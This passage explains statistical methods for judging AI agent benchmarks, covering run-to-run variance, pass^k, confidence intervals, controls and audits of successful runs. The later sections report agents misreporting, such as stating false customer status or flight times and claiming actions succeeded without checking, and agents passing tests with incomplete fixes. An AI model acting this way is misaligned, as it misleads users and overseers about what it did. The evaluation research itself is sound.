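Keeping only the tasks that the agent passed without a perturbation makes the problem worse. *MAGMA-Bench* defines "conditional robustness" as the share of these tasks that the agent passes again under a perturbation. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task would score about 80% even if the perturbation did nothing, and an agent with a 50% chance would score about 50%. The benchmark's documentation therefore warns that the measure has to be read together with the success rate.

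A second clean run would show how much of the apparent loss is chance. The robotics study *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) uses this idea to test a method for correcting a robot's movements. It takes the share of failed attempts that succeed when rerun with the correction and subtracts the share that succeed when rerun without it. The subtraction is important here because three runs from the same starting point included both successes and failures for 39% to 60% of starting points, depending on the task.

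### How much identical runs differ

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The study tested three models in two software frameworks at two settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every problem, for a total of 60,000 runs. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A developer who ran two versions of an agent once each could therefore see a gain of 2 or 3 points even if the new version was no better.

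Half of the combinations ran at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token, the small piece of text it writes at each step. At 0, the model always chooses the most likely token, but identical inputs can still give different outputs. The hardware can do the arithmetic in a different order each time, and tiny rounding differences are enough to change a token. In one framework, Qwen3-32B's scores at temperature 0 ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

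Setting the temperature to 0 can also change how well the agent performs. It lowered the average score of DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, from 31.4% to 20.4%. An evaluator who does this to reduce noise may be measuring a configuration that nobody would deploy.

Small differences grow because everything an agent writes becomes part of its later input. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to change how a web framework handles pages of results. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the problem. If the failed run had been a perturbed one, someone reading its trajectory could have plausibly but wrongly blamed the perturbation for the failure.

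The variation also occurs outside coding. In the web tasks of *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026), 12.1% to 14.3% of outcomes changed between reruns of the three main conditions, again at temperature 0 and with a fixed random seed.

Averaging over hundreds of tasks hides how much results on a single task can vary from run to run. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) tested six pairings of a model with agent software on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each pairing 52 times. The typical variation within a pairing was larger than the gap between the best and worst averages. When two pairings were compared on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. The researchers estimate that telling pairings apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

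Repeated clean runs can understate how much an agent's results vary by chance when the environment changes. In *AgentFaultBench* (2026), repeated clean runs of one configuration agreed in all 18 pairs, but 14 of 36 pairs disagreed when a tool began limiting how often the agent could call it. Another configuration of the same model disagreed in only 2 of 36 pairs under the same fault, so the extra variation depended on the agent as well as the fault.

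Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, estimated the noise from three baseline runs and applied that estimate to versions they had run only once. They first checked whether other versions varied as much as the baseline, using nine that they had repeated, and eight did, approximately. This is a sensible way to save runs when testing changes to an agent's instructions, but the rate-limit result shows why it is risky for faults.

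### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Besides pass@1, the single-run success rate used earlier, repeated runs allow two other scores. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p* and its runs are independent, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k = *p*^*k*.

The benchmark score is the average over tasks. Two invented agents with the same pass@1 show why the distinction matters.

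| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | 80% | over 99.9% | 33% |
| Always solves 80% of tasks and never the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The inconsistent agent is more useful if someone can check the results and retry the failures, because it will eventually solve almost everything. If each attempt sends a payment or an email, the consistent agent is safer. Its failures are also predictable, so the user can learn which tasks not to give it.

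The evaluator doesn't know *p* and has to estimate these scores from *m* runs, of which *c* succeeded. The standard estimates, which Bjarnason and colleagues use, are

pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*) and pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The second formula gives the fraction of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. For DeepSWE-preview in one framework, pass@1 was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was only 15.5%.

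The largest differences in consistency appear in ThinkingBox-Bench, a set of 507 business tasks such as changing a hotel booking. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran each model 20 times on every task. Each attempt started from the same records, and a program checked the final database.

| Model | pass@1 | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed |
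|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same pass@1, but Opus 5 passed every run on nearly twice as many tasks, while GPT-5.4 had more than twice as many tasks whose outcome varied between runs. Such tasks can succeed in the clean run and fail in the perturbed run by chance, so single-run comparisons would be much less trustworthy for GPT-5.4.

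The counts are easier to interpret than the paper's pass^20 scores. Li and colleagues describe pass^20 as the observed success rate raised to the twentieth power, so a task that failed once in 20 runs scores 0.95^20, or 36%. They report 30.62% for GPT-5.4, whereas Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* reports 25.25%, which corresponds to 128 of 507 tasks.

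Some of this variation comes from outside the agent. Another model plays the user and words its replies differently each time, and a connection error counts as a failed run. Including this variation may be right for a customer, but a developer trying to improve the agent would benefit from holding the user's replies fixed in some runs.

An agent can have a high pass^k even if its success depends on its assumptions holding, as with the agent that always buys from its old notes. The evaluator therefore needs repeated runs both with and without the change.

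### The single runs in AgentPerturb

*AgentPerturb*, by Xu, Han and colleagues, tests agents with many perturbations and few repetitions, so it is a good example of how each of those choices affects the results. The paper illustrates its twelve kinds of edit with a coding task.

| Edited text | Something missing | Something irrelevant added | Something wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | How long to keep cached data | An earlier request about deployment | The wrong branch of the code |
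| Written procedures | A required approval | An obsolete review process | An instruction to merge before testing |
| Earlier context | The error report needed for diagnosis | A discussion of another project | A setting attributed to the wrong module |
| Tool descriptions | A required input | Duplicate names for one operation | A misspelled tool name |

Ten models each ran 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which covers work across ordinary software applications. Each model ran every task once clean and once with each of the twelve edits, for a total of 25 clean runs and 300 perturbed runs per benchmark.

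The earlier average relative losses of 21.8% and 26.4% correspond to drops from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon. Every model did worse on both benchmarks, so scores fell in all 20 comparisons. If the edits had no effect, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, so the overall drop is very hard to explain by chance.

The results for individual models are much less certain. On Toolathlon, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 7.1% with the edits. Their reported losses, 55.6% and 40.8%, differ only because GLM-5.2 had passed four of the 25 clean tasks and Qwen3.8-Max had passed three.

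Bjarnason and colleagues' results suggest how large chance differences in scores could be. A single run's score over 500 tasks typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With 25 equally variable tasks, it would be about 6.7 points. Each clean run in *AgentPerturb* is also the baseline for twelve perturbed ones, so one lucky clean success can make all twelve edits look more harmful.

Some differences are still too large to dismiss as chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 88.0 to 47.0 on APEX-Agents, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell only from 84.0 to 80.3. Their clean scores were similar, so nobody could have predicted from those scores that Pro would cope far better.

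The earlier result that false tool descriptions did the most harm rests on less evidence. Hunyuan-3-High's drop of 21.1 points is a net loss of four tasks across 19 edits, compared with a loss of one task for each of the other two changes to its tool list. Even if only four outcomes changed and all were losses, chance would produce a result that lopsided one time in eight. The earlier tests of silent tool faults suggest the same result, but this comparison alone couldn't establish the difference.

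Successful runs also used more tokens under the edits. For Hunyuan-3-High, the average rose by 73%, although the median hardly changed. Most of the increase came from a few runs that kept repeating steps, and testing each edit only once would often miss them.

Xu, Han and colleagues then read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a task after passing the clean version. In 27 of them, the agent never said that a value or conclusion might be wrong. In two, it briefly expressed doubt. In the last, it stated the problem clearly, then gave up without asking the user or rechecking the source. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a wrong value and continue to use it.

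In one case, the agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add. The correct answer was $5,871.6 million, which is the target's earnings of $466 million multiplied by the difference between two valuation multiples, 17.1 and 4.5. The researchers deleted the 17.1 from the notes carried over from an earlier conversation, but it still appeared twice in a presentation the agent could read. The agent instead multiplied 466 by 4.5 and reported $2,097.0 million, which is the price of the acquisition.

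That error follows directly from the edit, so it is good evidence of what the agent does when a number is missing. Chance is a more serious possibility for the group of 30, because the researchers selected runs that fit the same pattern an inconsistent agent produces without any edit. They justify the pairing by saying that "any difference within a pair is attributable to the single perturbed target". The edit is the only planned difference between the two runs, but runs with identical setups can also have different outcomes.

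The published numbers allow a partial check. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 7 of the 25 Toolathlon tasks in single clean runs, without edits. Those seven tasks had 84 perturbed runs, and the audit lists 20 failures among them, leaving 64 successes. The model's overall score of 21.4% in 300 perturbed runs also corresponds to about 64 successes, so it almost never succeeded on tasks it had failed clean. If the edits had no effect, the model would pass those seven tasks about 76% of the time, and the probability of passing all seven in single clean runs would be about 15% at most. The edits therefore probably caused some of the 20 failures, but nobody can tell which ones from the outcomes alone.

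The audit also has no comparison group. The researchers did not report how often the agent expressed doubt in perturbed runs that succeeded, so the 27 silent failures don't show that more doubt would have helped.

Four more clean runs of each task would have raised the number of runs per model on each benchmark from 325 to 425, an increase of about 31%, and could have shown which clean successes the model repeats. That would be a better use of money than adding a thirteenth kind of edit.

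### Two agents with 100 runs in each condition

In an invented example, agents A and B each make 100 independent clean runs and 100 independent perturbed runs. Each succeeds in 80 of its clean runs.

| | Clean | After the change | Drop, with 95% interval | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 72% | 8 ± 12 points | −4 to 20 |
| Agent B | 80% | 20% | 60 ± 11 points | 49 to 71 |

If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the observed success rates and there are *n* runs in each condition, the approximate 95% interval for the drop is

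(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*].

For agent A, the 95% confidence interval for the drop is 0.08 ± 1.96 × √[(0.16 + 0.2016) / 100], or 8 ± 12 percentage points. If an evaluator repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true drop.

Agent B's failures are clearly related to the perturbed condition. Agent A's result is compatible with anything from no effect to a drop of 20 points, so it would be a mistake to report that agent A "showed no significant drop" and is therefore robust. If a company can accept a loss of at most 10 points, this result doesn't yet show that agent A meets that standard. The data do show that agent A lost less than agent B, since the difference between their drops is 52 ± 16 points.

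More runs narrow the interval slowly, because its width is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*. With 400 runs in each condition, the same success rates for agent A would give an interval of 8 ± 6 points, which excludes zero. With 25 runs in each, the interval would be 8 ± 24 points.

An evaluator can work out the sample size beforehand by deciding on the smallest drop worth detecting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop *d* at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs needed in each condition is roughly

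*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *d*².

Detecting a drop from 80% to 72% takes about 440 runs. Detecting a drop from 80% to 20% takes about seven, although the approximation is poor for so few runs. Bjarnason and colleagues make the equivalent calculation for whole passes through a benchmark. With the variation typical of their results, detecting an improvement of 2 points takes nine passes for each agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36.

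A short pilot is therefore enough to find a catastrophic weakness. Detecting small differences takes many more runs, but many evaluators of changing environments only need to find weaknesses like agent B's.

### Why 100 runs may count for less

The intervals above assume that runs are independent. A hundred runs spread over 100 tasks can be, but ten runs of each of ten tasks usually aren't, because runs of the same task share whatever makes that task easy or hard.

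Suppose the change behind agent A's result breaks one task in ten and has no effect on the others. The agent succeeds 80% of the time on the unaffected tasks and never on the broken ones, so its average is 72%. An evaluator who picks ten tasks at random has a 35% chance of missing every broken one, in which case repeating those ten tasks a thousand times wouldn't reveal the problem.

Let *T* be the number of tasks and *m* the number of runs of each task in each condition. Let τ² be the variance of the true drop between tasks. Let *w* be the average across tasks of *p*(1 − *p*) in the clean condition plus *p*(1 − *p*) in the perturbed one. The variance of the estimated average drop is then

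(τ² + *w*/*m*) / *T*.

Li and colleagues give the corresponding formula for a single success rate. Extra runs of the same tasks reduce only *w*/*m*, while extra tasks reduce the whole expression. In this example, τ² is 0.0576 and *w* is 0.304.

| Design | Runs in each condition | Approximate 95% margin for the drop |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | 100 | ±12 points |
| 10 tasks, 10 runs each | 100 | ±18 points |
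| 10 tasks, 100 runs each | 1,000 | ±15 points |
| 100 tasks, 10 runs each | 1,000 | ±6 points |

Ten tasks with 100 runs each give a less precise average than 100 tasks with one run each, even though they take ten times as many runs. But single runs can't show whether the change breaks a few tasks completely or makes every task slightly harder. To tell which, an evaluator also needs repeated runs, at least on the tasks where something seems to have gone wrong.

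Nobody knows τ² in advance, so evaluators usually resample the data by task, a method called the cluster bootstrap. They draw tasks at random with replacement, keep all the clean and perturbed runs of each drawn task together, and recalculate the drop. They repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of these drops gives the interval.

The correction can be large. Treating Claude Opus 5's 10,140 runs on ThinkingBox-Bench as independent would give its score a standard error of about 0.5 points. Li and colleagues report 1.91 points after accounting for which runs share a task. *LEAF* (2026), a benchmark for robot agents, has the same issue on a smaller scale because its 120 test cases are three versions of each of 40 tasks. It compares models using a statistical test that treats each task's versions as a group.

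The larger margin is right when the evaluator wants to know how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind. If the evaluator only wants to know whether the agent would get the same score on the same tasks again, the smaller margin applies, because the variation between tasks doesn't matter. Bjarnason and colleagues' spread of 2.2 to 6.0 points measures how much scores vary when the same tasks are repeated.

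### An irrelevant change as a control

Repeated runs can show that agent B does worse in the perturbed condition, but not that the new morning fare is the reason. Perhaps updating a fare reloads the page and clears the payment form. The agent would then do worse after any update, even one that doesn't affect which flight to buy.

The evaluator can test this with a third condition in which the evening fare rises from £150 to £160. This control update should happen at the same moment and by the same mechanism as the rise in the morning fare. The morning flight, at £120, is still the right purchase. Suppose each agent makes another 100 runs in this condition.

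| | Clean | Evening fare rises to £160 | Morning fare rises to £142 | Drop beyond the irrelevant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 74% | 72% | 2 ± 12 points |
| Agent B | 80% | 78% | 20% | 58 ± 11 points |

Nearly all of agent B's drop remains after this comparison, so the new morning fare must be the cause. Most of agent A's small drop also appears with the irrelevant update, but the intervals are too wide to tell where it comes from. The disclosed-change control described earlier instead tests whether the agent copes once it knows what has changed.

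*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this kind of control can alter a conclusion. Changing the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed the model's answer in 14.9% of them, but merely paraphrasing one sentence changed it in 14.1%, a difference within chance. Without the paraphrase control, the first rate could have been mistaken for sensitivity to gender.

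They then reanalysed an earlier study of medical questions that had reported effects of gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 comparisons still showed a significant effect beyond that of paraphrasing. The same method found clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies, so the control doesn't remove every effect. These tests used single answers to prompts rather than agent runs, but an agent that reads a changed page faces the same problem at every step.

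Identical reruns can make an agent look more stable than it is. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave three models 150 short tasks that each required the right tool call. In ten identical reruns at temperature 0, only one to four tasks ever changed outcome. The researchers then reworded the requests without changing their meaning, for instance by adding a generic instruction to use the tools. Average accuracy barely moved, but the standard deviations they report imply that up to 4.4% of individual outcomes differed between two wordings. They describe the variation from rewording as 11 to 58 times larger than the variation from reruns, but that ratio is inflated because it compares variation in individual outcomes with variation in the average score. Still, for at least some models, an evaluator who had only rerun the original wording would have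 underestimated how much outcomes vary.

The control has to resemble the real change in size as well as timing. Yang and colleagues limited each paraphrase to about the same share of the text as the edit it was compared with. In *AgentPerturb*, irrelevant additions were the most damaging of the three types of edit on APEX-Agents, and the instructions for creating them often asked for at least 300 words. A wrong tool name might change a few characters, so subtracting the effect of a long addition from the effect of that error would make the error look harmless.

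When the right kind of control is unclear, the evaluator can use several. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) studies models that repeatedly read their own output, and inserts text partway through a run. Its controls include inserting nothing, an off-topic paragraph, or random words. If an effect appears with the meaningful text but not with the random words, the extra length alone can't explain it.

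Another way to check is to vary the strength of the change. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on a website that reports it has saved something when it hasn't, and varied how many of the agent's first attempts to save failed this way, from zero to three. For all three agents tested, the success rate fell with each additional false report. Chance is unlikely to produce such a consistent decline, though each false report also gives the agent more work to redo.

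The order of the runs matters too, because the agent or its surroundings can drift. In the robot study, identical code ran in eleven rounds, and the success rate ranged over 14.5 points. Chance alone would produce a range of about 9 points if the runs were independent. The researchers found no cause. Companies that host models can also update them or reroute requests without telling anyone, as Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out. An evaluator who makes all the clean runs on Monday and all the perturbed runs on Thursday may attribute such a shift to the fare rise. Running the clean, irrelevant and relevant conditions in random order over the same days prevents this without adding runs.

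## Looking for luck in the steps of successful runs

Repeated runs can show that an agent succeeds 80% of the time, but not how. An evaluator can read the successful runs to find habits that would cause trouble after a change, such as never rereading the fares, without first doing hundreds of perturbed runs.

### What a pass can hide

An agent can pass after skipping a check, breaking a rule or finishing only the part of the work that the grader tests. It can also pass by blindly repeating nearly the same attempt until one works. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases that other evaluators found in trajectories. Some agents were supposed to reproduce a figure by running scripts but read the result from a text file instead. Others charged or refunded customers more than double the correct amount. In one study the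 paper cites, the maintainers of software projects would have rejected half of the patches that passed a benchmark's tests.

Reading trajectories can also show that a score is too low. Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in a set of airline customer-service tasks had understated pass^5 by nearly 50%.

Nobody can read thousands of trajectories closely, so researchers have automated parts of the review. Some methods compare each run with other successful runs of the same task, and others check it against written rules.

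### How AgentLens grades a passing run

Sahoo and colleagues built AgentLens to compare runs, and they call a pass "lucky" if the agent reached it by a disorderly route. Their main data are 1,815 runs, 1,136 of which passed, by eight models on 47 software-repair tasks.

AgentLens first labels each step as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). The label can depend on earlier steps. Reading a file usually counts as exploration, but it counts as verification if the agent has just edited that file. Fixed rules assign the labels without a language model. The labels matched the consensus of five software engineers and two language models on 93.8% of 192 sampled steps.

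The program then merges five passing runs of the same task into a reference graph. Equivalent steps become a shared path, and the graph branches where the runs took different approaches. When AgentLens evaluates a run, it leaves that run out of the reference graph.

Finally, it gives the run a score *q* from 0 to 100:

*q* = 0.25 × coverage + 0.25 × coherence + 0.18 × stage completeness + 0.12 × workflow similarity + 0.10 × alignment + 0.10 × outcome.

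Each part is scored from 0 to 100. Coverage is the share of steps on the closest reference path that the run also took. Stage completeness is the share of the reference's kinds of step that the run matched at least once. Workflow similarity compares the order of those kinds, and alignment compares the order of the individual steps. The outcome is 100 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so every pass gets ten points automatically.

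Coherence is the only part besides the outcome that doesn't compare the run with the reference. As a fraction, it is

coherence = forward moves / (forward moves + backward moves) × (1 − blind retries / all moves).

Moving from exploration to implementation counts as forward, and moving from verification back to exploration counts as backward. Moves between steps of the same kind count only toward the total. A run of 12 moves, with six forward, two backward and four blind retries, scores 6/8 × 8/12, or 50 out of 100.

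A passing run is "Ideal" if *q* is at least 70, "Solid" from 47 up to 70, and a "Lucky Pass" below 47. By these cutoffs, 229 passes were Ideal, 785 were Solid and 122 (10.7%) were Lucky.

### Five kinds of lucky run

AgentLens uses fixed rules to sort the 122 runs into five categories. The last column of the table relates these categories to the kinds of luck defined at the start.

| Category | Runs | What the agent did | Kind of luck it suggests |
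|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | Made a fix within eight steps and never tested it | Assumption-dependent |
| Brute-force convergence | 42 | Repeated attempts or went in circles until something worked | Chance |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | Made a partial fix that the tests accepted | Grader-dependent |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | Searched at great length without focus | Probably none |
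| Divergent but valid | 15 | Made a sound fix by an unusual route | None |

The last two categories have little to do with luck. In one run, GPT-4.1 made a one-line fix, and its tests passed at step 43. It then looked through the same directories for another 57 steps. The run used 2.6 million tokens, and that inefficiency is a good reason to avoid the agent, but it doesn't cast doubt on the fix.

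The third category may include compact but complete fixes. AgentLens classifies a fix as partial largely because it overlaps little with the reference, and nobody checked the patches by hand.

One task in a web-request library produced 16 of the 122 Lucky Passes. GPT-4o's best run on that task earned 88 points by finding the faulty line, fixing it, adding a test and running the relevant tests. Opus 4.6 passed with 33 points after making an edit it never checked. GPT-5.3-Codex got 32 points and, according to the published case study, wrote a script to reproduce the bug but never edited the source code. GPT-4.1 spent 34 steps reading and searching, made no edits, and passed with 22 points.

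A pass without a fix suggests that the tests pass even on the broken program, or that AgentLens missed an edit. The paper doesn't establish which. An evaluator should inspect the final patch and run the tests on the original code before blaming the agent's working habits.

The share of Lucky Passes varied greatly between models.

| Model | Lucky share of passes | Pass rate (rank) | Average *q* of passing runs (rank) |
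|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 87.9% (1) | 66.2 (2) |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 86.8% (2) | 67.4 (1) |
| Opus 4.6 | 18.7% | 77.3% (3) | 56.7 (6) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 19.4% | 64.6% (4) | 56.1 (7) |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.2% | 59.9% (5) | 54.7 (8) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 15.3% | 45.9% (6) | 58.3 (5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6% | 42.9% (7) | 59.2 (4) |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 34.9% (8) | 63.4 (3) |

All eight ranks change, although the top two models only swap places. GPT-4o rises five places because its few successes were tidy, and it stays third when the comparison covers only the 22 tasks that every model solved. The models also passed in different ways, with Opus 4.6 producing 17 of the 19 minimal and unverified passes. This matters when an agent will work where its edits can silently fail.

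### Whether a low score means luck

The cutoff of 47 has a weak basis. Sahoo and colleagues took it from a different score,

*f* = 0.20 × alignment + 0.15 × coverage + 0.30 × coherence + 0.35 × timing,

where coverage refers to the whole graph and timing measures whether each kind of step came early, midway or late, as in the reference. They chose these weights on 278 other runs to separate passes from failures as well as possible. The best cutoff for *f* was 46.4, which they rounded up and applied to *q*. But *q* has different parts and gives every pass ten free points, so there is no particular reason why 47 should divide lucky passes from sound ones.

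Even for *f*, the weights are tuned to detect runs that look like failures. On the main data, a randomly chosen pass outscored a randomly chosen failure 76.6% of the time. Comparing each run with the most similar passing run raised this to 80.5%. Neither figure measures whether a pass with a low score is more likely to fail next time.

The 10.7% is therefore the share of passes that fall below a chosen cutoff, and the researchers report no results for other cutoffs. When they rebuilt the references from different passing runs, the share fell to 8.3%. Leaving out the divergent but valid runs lowers the original share to 9.4%.

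Unusual solutions are at a disadvantage because 65 of the 90 points that can vary between passing runs depend on how closely a run resembles the reference. GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug in a documentation tool, confirmed it, fixed it and checked the fix. The run scored 37 because it overlapped with only 11.3% of the reference, so it counts as a Lucky Pass although the work was careful.

The Lucky Pass label also matches signs of disorder less closely than its name suggests. Every kind of waste that AgentLens detects was more common in Ideal runs. Agents went back over failed changes in 47.6% of Ideal runs and 18.0% of Lucky Passes, and made blind retries in 44.5% and 39.3%, respectively. Sahoo and colleagues attribute this to length, since thorough runs have more steps in which something can go wrong. However, blind retries wasted more steps in Lucky Passes, at 11.4 per instance compared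 with 2.7 in Ideal runs.

Missing verification is more common but easy to overstate. The researchers list it as a problem in 94.3% of Lucky Passes, yet 65 of the 122 runs contained at least one verification step. The 94.3% presumably includes runs that checked something but skipped checks found in the reference.

Neither the paper nor its appendices test whether lucky runs repeat less often than others. The data would allow a rough test, since each model attempted each task about five times on average. An evaluator could take the tasks on which a model had both lucky and other passes and check how the share of lucky passes relates to the number of failures. One case in the appendices suggests that lucky passes may be repeatable. On one task in a machine-learning library, Opus 4.6 passed six times with a short, unverified fix. That looks more like a habit that works on this task than a fluke,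 though the paper doesn't report how many of the model's other attempts at the task failed.

Such a habit could still depend on assumptions that only a changed environment would expose. AgentLens would be awkward to use in that setting because its reference comes from runs in which nothing changed. If an agent finds a surprise while checking its work and goes back to explore, the backward move lowers its coherence, even though it may be the right response to a change. Before scoring perturbed runs this way, an evaluator would need to build the reference from successful perturbed runs and stop treating every return to exploration as a fault.

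### Correct outcomes with broken rules

Comparing a run with written rules avoids the problem of unusual solutions, as long as the rules allow them. *Beyond Task Completion*, the source of "The Phantom Booking", applies six checks to customer-service runs for a simulated airline and shop. A language model judges whether the agent

- followed the company's policy,
- described the policy correctly,
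- did what it claimed to have done,
- reported data correctly,
- respected the user's wishes, and
- answered the user's questions.

A success that fails any of the six is a "corrupt success". Three models attempted each task four times.

| Model and setting | Success | Success with all six checks passed | pass^4 | pass^4 with all six checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
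| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

Between 27% and 78% of successes were corrupt, depending on the model and setting. In the shop, Mistral had more successes than Kimi but fewer that passed every check.

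Some of the violations are serious. In one airline run, GPT-5 looked up a customer who claimed to be a Gold member, and the tool returned "regular". GPT-5 still described the customer as a Gold member when it passed the case to a human colleague. The run passed because the agent had looked up the customer and changed nothing in the database. In another run, Kimi told a user that a flight left at 5 p.m. when the tool had given 23:00. In a third, Mistral charged a user $209 after they had agreed to pay $69.

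GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the agents, so the judging could be biased in its favour. The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline setting and confirmed 94% to 95% for each model. That is good evidence that most flagged runs contained a violation, but it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. Not every confirmed case was the agent's fault, because the simulated user sometimes ended the conversation before the agent could act.

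The six checks also count equally, so an incomplete statement of policy disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised charge does. The percentage of corrupt successes is therefore a weak guide to how the agent would handle a change unless it is broken down by type.

### Breaches that would matter after a change

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and tool descriptions. Language models then compare the steps of each run with those rules and with a plan that AgentPex predicts for the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, earned a perfect score in 58 runs on customer-service tasks, but 48 of those runs contained at least one violation.

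By far the most common violation was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbade. It accounted for 449 of Claude's 723 violations and apparently occurred in 128 of its 140 runs, including failed ones. If so, at most 12 runs were free of it, and at least 46 of the 58 perfect-score runs contained it. The headline figure of 48 would hardly be lower if AgentPex had checked only for this violation.

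Other violations were rarer but more relevant. AgentPex found 30 skipped verifications across Claude's runs. In one perfect-score run, the agent cancelled two duplicate flight bookings and, without looking them up again, correctly told the customer that the cancellations had succeeded. If the tool had silently failed, as the calendar services did when they ignored an outdated field, the agent's report would have been false. The agent took a risk, but it may not have broken a rule, because rereading the bookings was part of the predicted plan and Sharma and colleagues don't cite an airline rule that required it.

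The table sorts examples from both studies by their likely importance in a changing environment.

| What the reader finds | Example | Would it matter after a change? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent contradicts what a tool returned | "Regular" becomes "Gold member" | Yes, because an agent that ignores a correct reading may also ignore a new price |
| The agent doesn't read back an important action | The two cancelled bookings | Yes, if the action can fail without an error |
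| The agent changes the user's choice without asking | Kimi switched to a gift card when the airline's system refused a certificate | Yes, because a surprise is what prompts the switch |
| The agent skips a check of identity | o4-mini did this seven times | It is a security problem whether or not anything changes |
| The agent does sums without the required calculator | Claude added two fares in its reply | Only if it gets the sum wrong |
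| The agent writes text and calls a tool together | Claude's 449 instances | Usually not |
| The agent offers an opinion | Claude told a customer that an itinerary "makes more sense" | No |

The sixth row has one exception. If an agent announces success in the same message as the call, it wrote the announcement before seeing the result, so a reader should count those cases with the missing checks.

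AgentPex's judgements are also less certain than its counts make them look. People checked 13 flagged runs in one of the three settings and found no false alarms, but the researchers scored each run only once, so they don't know how much the judge's verdicts vary. A single mistake can break several extracted rules and be counted more than once.

### Runs that leave the usual path

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) argues that leaving the usual path makes agents fail. If so, unusual steps would be a warning sign even in a run that passed and broke no rules. The paper uses data from the Toolathlon benchmark, where 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times.

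Lee looked at cases in which the same model both passed and failed the same task. There were 515 such pairs of model and task, and 488 had enough data. For each one, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs by other model families had used. If *C* is this set and *T* is the set of tools used in a run, the run's adherence to the usual path is

|*T* ∩ *C*| / |*T* ∪ *C*|,

the number of tools in both sets divided by the number in either. A run that uses two of three usual tools and one unusual tool scores 2/4, or 0.5.

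Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs by the same model on the same task, with a 95% interval from 0.043 to 0.077. Lee estimates that a difference of this size corresponds to a success rate 5.3 percentage points higher. The association appears on 56 of 70 tasks and holds under several other definitions of the usual path. Because each comparison involves one model and one task, differences in model strength or task difficulty cannot explain the association.

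It is too weak to identify a lucky run, though. In about 40% of the pairs, the successful runs did not follow the usual path more closely than the failed ones.

The paper's subtitle calls deviation "a causal mechanism of agent failure", but the data don't establish that. Lee argues that runs of the same model on the same task differ only in random sampling. That may be true, but the sampling affects everything the agent does. A badly written query early on could lead both to failure and to unusual tool calls as the agent tries to recover. The deviation would then be a symptom of the bad query rather than the cause of the failure. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved difference between runs could cause both deviation and failure.

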